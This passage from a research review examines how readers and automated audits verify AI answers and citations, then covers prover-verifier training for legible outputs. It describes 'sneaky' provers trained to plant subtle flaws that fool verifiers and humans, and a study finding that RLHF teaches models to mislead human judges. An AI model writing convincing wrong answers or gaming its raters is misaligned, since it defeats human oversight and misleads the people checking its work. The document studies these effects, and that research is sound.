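T2V measures time but not mistakes. The study doesn't show how often readers were fooled, because the annotators' own judgements decided which sentences had support. The researchers reviewed a small sample of the citations that annotators had marked as irrelevant, and judged that 13 of 16 in quoted answers and 17 of 40 in entailed ones had been falsely rejected. They did not report a similar check for escaped errors, where annotators accepted citations they should have rejected. An annotator who skimmed a source and clicked "yes" would have lowered T2V and raised coverage, although the researchers did drop people who clicked through too quickly or failed spot checks.

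The study also timed single sentences, but people may want to check a whole answer. Entailed answers are a little over half as long as quoted ones, so they have fewer sentences to check, but checking a whole one still took about as long or longer. This comparison includes only answers in which every sentence had a citation, which the researchers note may be the easiest to check. For readers who want to check everything, rewriting may therefore add less time than the single-sentence times suggest.

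Perceived usefulness doesn't measure correctness either. Asked which of two films had the director born earlier, Gemini picked the one whose director was born in 1956, though it gave 1937 as the other director's birth year. Annotators rated whether an answer seemed satisfying and concise, and someone reading quickly might well have rated this one highly. If people overrate wrong answers that sound fluent, part of the gain in perceived usefulness from free text is worth nothing.

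A correct citation can also lead to a bad source. The study assumed that the pages Google returned were trustworthy and tested only whether they supported the sentence. One answer on Indian property law quoted a sentence from a page of multiple-choice questions, where it was one of the statements students had to judge. Annotators were supposed to catch that kind of out-of-context quotation, but they had no reason to flag a page that was simply wrong.

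The use of crowd workers is another possible weakness. Before the main study, the researchers rated 20 questions from each of the four sets themselves and saw the same trends. That makes it less likely that careless annotators explain the results, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. Neither group consisted of experts checking material in their own field, such as lawyers checking a legal memo, who might behave differently.

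The annotators were also paid to check references, while ordinary readers can choose not to. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every platform. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references.

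### Faster checks that miss more errors

Later experiments have also counted errors, which T2V does not. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, pointing readers to the relevant paragraphs saved them time without making them miss more errors.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome result with a different aid. The method has a language model repeat the question with the key facts marked, and mark where its answer uses them. Matching colours show the reader which part of the question each step relies on. The links point to the question rather than to outside sources, but they serve much the same purpose as citations.

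In the test, 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the coloured highlights and the other saw the same text without them. The last two rows of the table apply the results to a hypothetical system that is right 90% of the time.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |
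| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |
| Escaped errors per 100 answers | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| False rejections per 100 answers | 14.0 | 19.1 |

With the highlights, people checked answers almost 25% faster but missed about 60% more errors. The highlights seem to have made an answer look well grounded, whether or not it was. Nguyen and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that it reduces the total number of wrong judgements when the system is usually right, which on their figures means more than about 75% of the time. But a missed error in a medical dose or a tax return can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look. Results varied a lot between students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

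The model-written explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, possibly for the same reason. The highlights were also the model's own account of its answer, and a model can highlight the right facts and still reason badly from them.

Two other studies measured effort without timing it. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared two ways of showing people the evidence for or against a claim. In one, they saw sentences in ranked order and could stop when they had read enough. In the other, they saw sentences that a language model had selected. People reached the right verdict 94% of the time with ranking and 74% with selection. They rarely chose a wrong verdict with either method, and the gap came mostly from cases where they couldn't decide, which made up 23% of the cases with selection. With ranking, people read 2.48 sentences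 on average when 1.88 would have been enough, so they had a fairly good sense of when to stop.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that open in steps. A reader can open an excerpt from the cited paper, then follow the excerpt's own citations to the evidence behind it. In a lab study, people who used these citations to revise AI-written claims produced substantially better revisions than people who used a tool for chatting with papers. Both groups put in similar effort, so the citations improved the revisions but didn't make the work faster.

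### Smaller citations

Citing a smaller piece of a source could reduce the time readers spend searching it. Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, argued that models should attach each citation to the part of the sentence it supports, so that readers don't have to guess. Their evidence that readers value this was indirect. Popular Wikipedia articles are more likely than obscure ones to place citations within a sentence, but popular articles also get more attention from editors, which could explain the difference. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trained a model to pick out supporting quotations before writing its answer, and reported that the quotations helped human evaluators check the answers.

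Citing smaller pieces also has a drawback. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 585 questions about long documents. They split each document into numbered chunks of one to 32 sentences, and the models cited chunks by number. For fairness, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Another language model scored the citations on whether each chunk was relevant and whether the chunks together supported the statement.

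Citations scored worst with chunks of one or two sentences. In 12 of 16 comparisons, they scored best with chunks of four to eight sentences, roughly a paragraph. Moving from the finest chunks to the best size raised the citation score by 2% to 97% (median 40%) and hardly changed the correctness of the answers. Wang and colleagues think small chunks separate sentences that depend on each other. In their example, one sentence names Alberic III, and the sentences after it give the family relationship that the answer needs. The model cites the sentence with the name, so a reader who follows the citation can't confirm the answer from it.

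Small chunks lowered the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the best chunk size raised the score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by about 70%, but raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion by only 2%. A benchmark that requires very small citations may therefore rank a weaker model above a stronger one.

Wang and colleagues did not time any readers, so it is still unknown how long checking takes people. A paragraph takes longer to read than a sentence, but if the sentence doesn't contain the whole answer, the reader has to go back to the source for the rest. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, paragraphs saved readers time over a whole article, but no group received single sentences. Settling the question would require a test that measures how long readers take to check the same answers with sentence and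 paragraph citations, and how many errors they miss.

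## Verbatim quotes and automatic citation audits

Timing readers, as Worledge and colleagues did, is slow and expensive, and it must be repeated whenever the system changes. A program that fetches every cited source and checks whether it supports the sentence can audit thousands of citations without a human reader. Such an audit could replace timing if it did the same work as a reader and reached the same verdicts as a careful person. Two audits from 2026 help show how close automatic audits come to meeting these conditions.

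### Three checks on each citation

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited reports by research agents, which are AI systems that search the web many times and write up what they find. The researchers work at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They gave 14 models questions that needed several sources, drawn from a pool of 130. An ordinary program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. Every pair then went through three checks:

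- Link Works asks whether the address returns a readable page, which a program can settle.
- Relevant Content asks whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence. A language model decides after reading up to 5,000 characters of the page.
- Fact Check asks whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A language model decides, and a fact fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain.

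The table gives the results as percentages. "Cited report" is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 99 | 91 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 99 | 90 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 97 | 84 | 54 |
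| Codex | 100 | 97 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 88 | 52 |
| Pixtral Large | 17 | 100 | 65 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 94 | 81 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 95 | 83 | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100 | 99 | 87 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 81 | 61 | 34 |
| OSS-120B | 40 | 84 | 69 | 24 |

A reader in a hurry might check only that a citation's link works and that the page is on the right topic. These two checks take the least effort but catch the fewest problems. Of GPT-5.4's citations, 94% would pass both, but only 48% passed the Fact Check.

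A sentence can fail a Fact Check even if it is true and its sources support it. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. The audit also judges each source separately, so a sentence that combines one fact from each of two sources will probably fail against both, even though together they fully support it. Worledge and colleagues' measure of citation coverage avoids this problem because it considers a sentence's citations together.

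### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then limited two of the models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, the steps in which an agent searches or opens a page. The table shows the share of citations that passed the Fact Check.

| Tool calls allowed | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
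| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

The reported average fall of about 42% is in percentage points, with a fall of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average score more than halved, while the other two scores stayed above 92% for both models.

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, arguing that a model with more pages to draw on is more likely to mix up which page said what. They may be right, but the scoring rule could produce a similar pattern. If a model that searches more also combines more sources in a sentence, more of its pairs will fail even when the sources together support the sentence.

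The samples also look small. At ten tool calls, Claude Opus 4.6's three scores exactly match 36, 36 and 29 passes out of 39 citations. Every "cited report" percentage in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model was tested on about 30 questions instead of the full 130. If so, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but two models are too few to establish how general it is.

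### Quotes that a program can match

A citation to a whole page still leaves the reader to find the right passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spare readers this search by attaching an exact quote to every claim. The test used four American clinical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote 222 questions from particular subsections, so the guidelines were known to contain the answers. All 14 models received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three sentences.

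Each answer went through four stages:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether a citation came after each claim. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. A program searched for the quote in the cited section. It ignored differences in capitals, dashes and spacing, and accepted an ellipsis if the remaining pieces appeared in the right order.
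4. A language model received the question, the claim and its quotes, and judged whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

String matching settles only the third stage. The second needs a rule about position, and the first and last need judgement.

Each percentage in the table is a share of all the claims a model made. The third column shows the results after a language model searched the retrieved sections for evidence that the quotes had left out. The last column shows the results after the researchers changed one instruction in the prompt, asking for quotes that support "every point" of a claim instead of short quotes.

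| Model | Has an exact quote | Quotes fully support claim | Same, after adding missing evidence | Quotes fully support claim, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 67% | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97% | 60% | 93% | 79% |
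| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 59% | 91% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 36% | 86% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 36% | 82% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 55% | 21% | 43% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% | 8% |

All but three small models now have little trouble copying a passage exactly. Every one of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotes passed the string match, yet the quotes fully supported only 37% of its claims. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start.

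Most of the gaps were omissions. Among about 7,000 claims with an exact quote, the judge found only two that the quote contradicted. For Claude Opus 5, the missing evidence was usually in sections the model had already received. Long sentences contributed to the problem because they contain more points for a quote to cover. But even for claims under 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotes gave full support 59% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

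The original prompt also asked for short quotes, which may have hurt some models more than others. Under the new instruction, the share of claims with quotes that were fully supported rose by 11 percentage points on average. The quotes also became 27% longer, so readers would have more to read.

GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer. They covered 50% of its claims under the nearest-claim rule, and 84% if each citation can count for up to three claims. Under Onweller and colleagues' rule, most of these claims would count as cited and might then fail the Fact Check. The same answer could therefore be marked down for different reasons in the two audits, so their scores aren't comparable.

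### What a pass leaves for the reader

| What the machine confirms | Work it saves the reader | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | Trying dead links | The page may be about something else |
| The page is on topic | Opening irrelevant pages | The page may not contain the claim |
| The quote is exact | Finding the passage and comparing the wording | The quote may mislead out of context or cover only part of the claim |
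| The source or quote supports the claim | Judging whether the two match | The source may be weak or out of date, or other evidence may disagree |

String matching is particularly weak at catching quotes taken out of context. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for adults under 70 "unless they have a history of bleeding", and a model's quote stops before "unless". The quote is exact, so it passes the third stage. It also passes the fourth, because the judge at that stage isn't given the surrounding text. To notice the omission, a reader would have to open the guideline, which the quote was meant to make unnecessary.

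Weak sources were less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues because they chose the guidelines themselves, although one dates from 2019. They stress that a fully supported claim can still be clinically wrong, for example if its source is outdated. A research agent on the open web doesn't have sources chosen for it in this way. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) studied agents answering real users' questions about cryptocurrency, where figures can go stale within hours and an accurately cited figure from last month can mislead someone investing today. Human annotators found seven types of error that citation checks and scoring by a language model did not reliably catch.

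Omitted evidence is even harder to check, because nothing on the page reveals it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that checking claims against their citations skips claims that have none, and can't show whether a model picked the one study that supports its claim. To find out, a checker has to search the wider literature, which can take hours for a single claim.

### How closely machine judges agree with people

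Both audits rely on a language model's judgement in their last step, so it matters how well the model agrees with people. Onweller and colleagues report that people reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts to calibrate the judge, but give no agreement rate.

Zhang and colleagues had two annotators each judge 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the verdicts of the machine judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The annotators agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs, and with each other on 91%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.858 and 0.810 between the judge and the two annotators, and 0.853 between the annotators. By this measure, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

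Wherever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge was stricter. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims that the judge had marked as fully supported. But of the 30 it had marked as partly supported, one annotator judged four to be fully supported and the other judged five. If the same pattern held for Claude Opus 5, its share of fully supported claims would be around 46% instead of 37%. The sample is small, and both annotators co-wrote the paper.

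The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash with Grok 4.3 as the judge, the share of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims rated as fully supported fell from 74% to 54%. The five best models kept the same order under all three judges tested, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Other validations have given mixed results. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-4o mini, on five kinds of citation judgement and found kappas of 0.788 to 0.879 against the majority view of three people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three machine judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims, but with another on only 80% to 90%. The annotators labelled different claims, which may explain some of the gap, but one was also more willing to accept borderline cases, so agreement with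 humans depends on who the annotators are.

Machine judges can also be more lenient than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model agreed only 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim the researchers had rejected. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%, so unclear writing also makes an audit less reliable.

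People's labels can also shift when they see the machine's. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on entries to an annual evaluation of search technology. Their labels matched 56% of the time when people worked from scratch and 72% when people edited the model's labels. Agreement may have been higher in the second case because people kept labels they would not have chosen themselves. But when the researchers examined disagreements, an independent human judge agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judge.

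### When the human checkers are wrong

These comparisons treat the human verdict as the standard. The DeepFact study tested that assumption by planting claims with known answers among those that experts had to check. The experts were doctoral students who had published in the relevant field. Each wrote six research questions, which AI research agents answered with long reports, and then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. They knew the material contained hidden tests, and their full pay depended on passing them.

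Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims right. Of those claims, 120 contained seeded errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a finding stretched to cover too many cases, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84%. If the scoring only separated supported claims from unsupported ones, the experts missed between 28% and 47% of the seeded errors. The exact rate is uncertain because the test set covers 15 reports, which implies only about five experts at three reports each.

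Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues then tried a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI checker examined the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with the expert, it had to supply evidence and a written argument. The expert weighed the AI's case against their own and kept or changed their verdict. The experts were told that both they and the AI could be wrong, but not how good the AI was. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third, with a stronger AI checker each time. These three audits and the first round, in which the experts worked alone, make up the four rounds in the study's headline result.

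In the first audit, the AI was right about 73% of the time on the hidden claims and the experts 61%, but together they reached 80%, which is complementary performance in Fok and Weld's sense. The gain came because experts switched to the AI's answer four times out of five when it was right and they had been wrong, but only about one time in six when it was wrong and they had been right. In the 11% of cases where both were wrong, the error remained because an audit reopens only the claims on which the two disagree.

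According to Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, someone starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. That is plausible, but the experts also reviewed the same claims a second, third and fourth time, with better evidence each time, so the study can't separate the effect of auditing from the effect of looking again.

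The procedure is also somewhat circular. The researchers' own AI checker scored best on the benchmark after versions of it had supplied many of the arguments that shaped the benchmark's answers. They address this partly by testing it on older benchmarks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with existing labels, it disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. After auditing those cases, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%, which would mean about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes came from problems with the labels.

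This makes high agreement between a machine judge and a person less reassuring, since both may miss the same error. The problem is probably worse for DeepFact, whose experts had to weigh a claim against a whole research literature, than for Zhang and colleagues, whose annotators compared a sentence with a quote or two.

### Scores without minutes

DeepFact is the only one of these projects that recorded how long people spent. Building the benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes a claim. On the test set, the first round used 65.5% of the experts' time and covered all 621 claims. The three audits that followed used 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7% of the time and covered 361, 247 and 182 claims. Each claim therefore took a little over half as long in the first audit as in the first round, and less than a third as long in the later audits. The audits were faster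 partly because the experts had seen the claims before.

The other audits measure whether an answer comes with the evidence needed to check it, not how long the check takes. Worledge and colleagues' T2V differed between quoted and reworded sentences even when both were fully supported, but an audit would score them the same.

An answer can score better on an audit and still take longer to check. Zhang and colleagues' new instruction improved most models' scores, but it also led to longer quotes, which might take longer to read. They might also save time overall, if readers no longer need to look up the guideline. Nobody has timed readers on the two versions. For now, an audit is most useful before a timing study, to screen out answers that no reader could confirm from the evidence provided.

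## Training models to write solutions that are easy to check

Audits and timing studies test answers that a model has already written, but developers could also train a model to write outputs that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

Their goal was legibility, meaning that a reader can follow a solution and would spot any error in it. A legible solution doesn't have to show how the model found its answer, and neither do the explanations that Fok and Weld consider useful.

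### What training for right answers does to the writing

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve math problems with reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of the ones that score well. A program scored each solution only on whether its final answer matched the known one. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

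People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of a less heavily trained one, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers. The decline was steepest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

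### The game step by step

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment, training the prover had taken about a thousand times more computing power than training the verifier. The verifier stands in for a human reader, who may also be less capable than the prover. A small model can read far more solutions than people can, and researchers can vary its size to study the effect of the gap in ability.

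The training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for each model, so that the two never train on the same problem. They used a standard set of school problems and added 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated.
2. The verifier learns to predict correctness. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct one higher. If one solution scores two points more than another, the verifier is in effect 88% sure that the first is the correct one.
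3. The prover learns to win over the verifier. Half the time its instructions tell it to be helpful, and the training rewards solutions that are correct and convincing. The other half, they tell it to slip in a subtle flaw, and the training rewards solutions that are wrong and convincing. The same model plays both roles.
4. Both models go back to their starting state, and a new round begins. The verifier's training set now includes solutions from the latest prover, including the wrong ones that fooled the previous verifier.

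Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. A trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to learn a new one.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem. The table applies the rule to four invented solutions.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
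|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Training gives the helpful prover the same penalty for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier as for a wrong one. This discourages correct solutions that are hard to follow, which probably explains part of the method's loss of accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness ahead of convincingness, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics. Late in that training, a very small model could still easily distinguish the two kinds of solution, while under the rule in the table the small model did no better than guessing by the last round.

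Training also depended on the verifier's size, and went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote gibberish. One solution to a question about a father's age contained repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and ended with an answer in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

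### Completeness and soundness

The game is meant to satisfy two conditions from the theory of proof systems. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and π(x) the solution that prover π writes for problem x.

- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

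Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept each of its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that a comparable model could write. If a person takes the verifier's place, each failure of soundness is an escaped error, and each failure of completeness is either a false rejection or a problem the prover got wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the two conditions hold exactly when the game reaches a stable point. The verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then chooses its best reply. At a stable point, the verifier correctly scores every solution it sees. If a wrong solution could earn a higher score, the sneaky prover would switch to it, so the point would not be stable.

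The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which no real model can be. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool. They tested the verifier by training new sneaky provers against it. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, at least within the attackers' 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of its computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

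### Testing the solutions on people

The verifier only stands in for human judges, so the main question is whether people find solutions that satisfy it easier to judge. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four people who did no better than chance. Half of the solutions were correct. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and were not told whether their judgements were right.

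Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, but its solutions were only about as legible.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute for each solution. They spotted most of the wrong ones at first but became less accurate with solutions from later rounds. Everyone saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, because practice would normally make people more accurate.

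OpenAI's examples show how the flaws changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round sets up the problem correctly but then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. One from the third round makes Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 years old and her father 75. Every multiplication is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake. Not all late flaws were this subtle. For example, another third-round solution gave November 11 days.

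If the pilot is right, people became easier to fool over the rounds of training, even as the verifier became harder to fool. The verifier improved because it trained on each round's tricks, while people faced better tricks each time without such training. This matters if a model has learned to mislead, but it isn't a problem for someone who sees only the helpful prover's solutions.

The main study may have exaggerated how badly people judged the model trained only for right answers. The researchers asked people to judge the whole solution, but the training counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. If the study used the same standard to score people's judgments, it counted rejecting a garbled solution with a correct final answer as an error, although the rejection was reasonable. The time limit also counts against long solutions, however clear they are, and the instructions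 told contractors that they might not have time to read everything.

### The legibility tax

The game produced a less accurate model than training for right answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the results as about 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for training on answers, a gap called the legibility tax. OpenAI says the game kept half of the performance gain from training on answers, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

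These figures allow a rough estimate of whether legibility is worth the loss in accuracy. Suppose people misjudge 10% of the legible solutions and 20% of the others (rounding "nearly twice as many errors" up to twice), and that they misjudge right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

| Per 100 problems (illustrative error rates) | Trained in the game | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 40 | 20 |
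| Escaped errors | 4 | 4 |
| False rejections | 6 | 16 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 54 | 64 |
| Solutions to redo | 42 | 32 |

The legible model makes twice as many mistakes, but people miss half as large a share of them, so they accept the same number of wrong solutions from each model. They accept more correct solutions from the other model and have fewer to redo. They would accept more correct solutions from the legible model only if they misjudged more than 20% of its solutions, and therefore more than 40% of the other model's. The table leaves out that legible solutions are quicker to judge, but on school mathematics a 20-point drop in accuracy could easily cancel that benefit.

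The calculation changes if training for legibility doesn't lower accuracy. If a model were right 80% of the time and as legible as the one trained in the game, people would accept 72 correct solutions and two wrong ones per hundred problems.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method exaggerated the tax, because the prover's solution had to serve as both its working and its explanation. They suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second rewrite its working so that a person can follow it. They also acknowledged that stopping the training on answers early might have given a less accurate but more legible model, which would have been a fairer comparison.

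### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, built a version of the two-model system. They train the solver only to get answers right, then keep it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working so that a verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. They call this a decoupled game because checkability no longer competes with correctness.

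Kim and Lee had to change the definition of completeness. Under the original definition, a prover that makes a single mistake fails. They require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, so a system can get some problems wrong and still be complete. They also add a condition called faithfulness, which requires the translator's answer to match the solver's.

The rest of the game is similar to the original. Both translators try to write convincing solutions, the faithful one with the solver's answer and the sneaky one with a wrong answer. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer in advance, so it knows what to avoid without solving the problem. Kim and Lee tested every system on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

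| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator (decoupled game) | 56.9% |
| Single prover (coupled game) | 22.3% |

The solver and the decoupled system differ by about one problem in the whole test. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it is unsurprising that there was almost no loss of accuracy. A translator that copied the solver's text would also have kept the accuracy, so the result matters only if the rewritten solutions are easier to check.

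Kim and Lee have little evidence on that point. They did not test the solutions on people. They report that the translator's writing became shorter and more structured. They also report that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. But they ran only two rounds, and their models were small and old by 2026 standards. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. This gap in size is much narrower than the one OpenAI used, and Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier too close in ability to the prover led to poor legibility.

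The coupled game also did much worse here than in OpenAI's original study, achieving about a quarter of the accuracy gain from training on answers rather than half. Kim and Lee suggest this was because the single prover had no room to work through the problem before it started its proof. In the decoupled game, the solver could write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of working, and the translator could then write as many again. If lack of working space caused most of the shortfall, a single model with a private scratchpad might avoid it too, and their decoupled game would be unnecessary.

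This solver is wrong 43% of the time, and the translator then has to write up a wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's training, the translator loses reward when it makes a wrong answer more convincing than average. But it can't look up the right answer once it is in use, so it may give a person a clear argument for a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues' highlights made wrong answers look well grounded, so it is worth testing whether these write-ups mislead people too. The same question arises when models rewrite machine-checked proofs for mathematicians to read.

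### Training models to convince people

Training in the prover-verifier game checks the prover's solutions against an answer key. Most chatbots have instead been trained partly on human judgement, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some errors, this training can reward errors that are hard to notice.

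Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. The researchers had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

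Wen and colleagues trained the models against automatic stand-ins for human approval. For reading, they tried one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people typically wrote two or three simple tests.

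| Task and reward | Rise in share of outputs people approved | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

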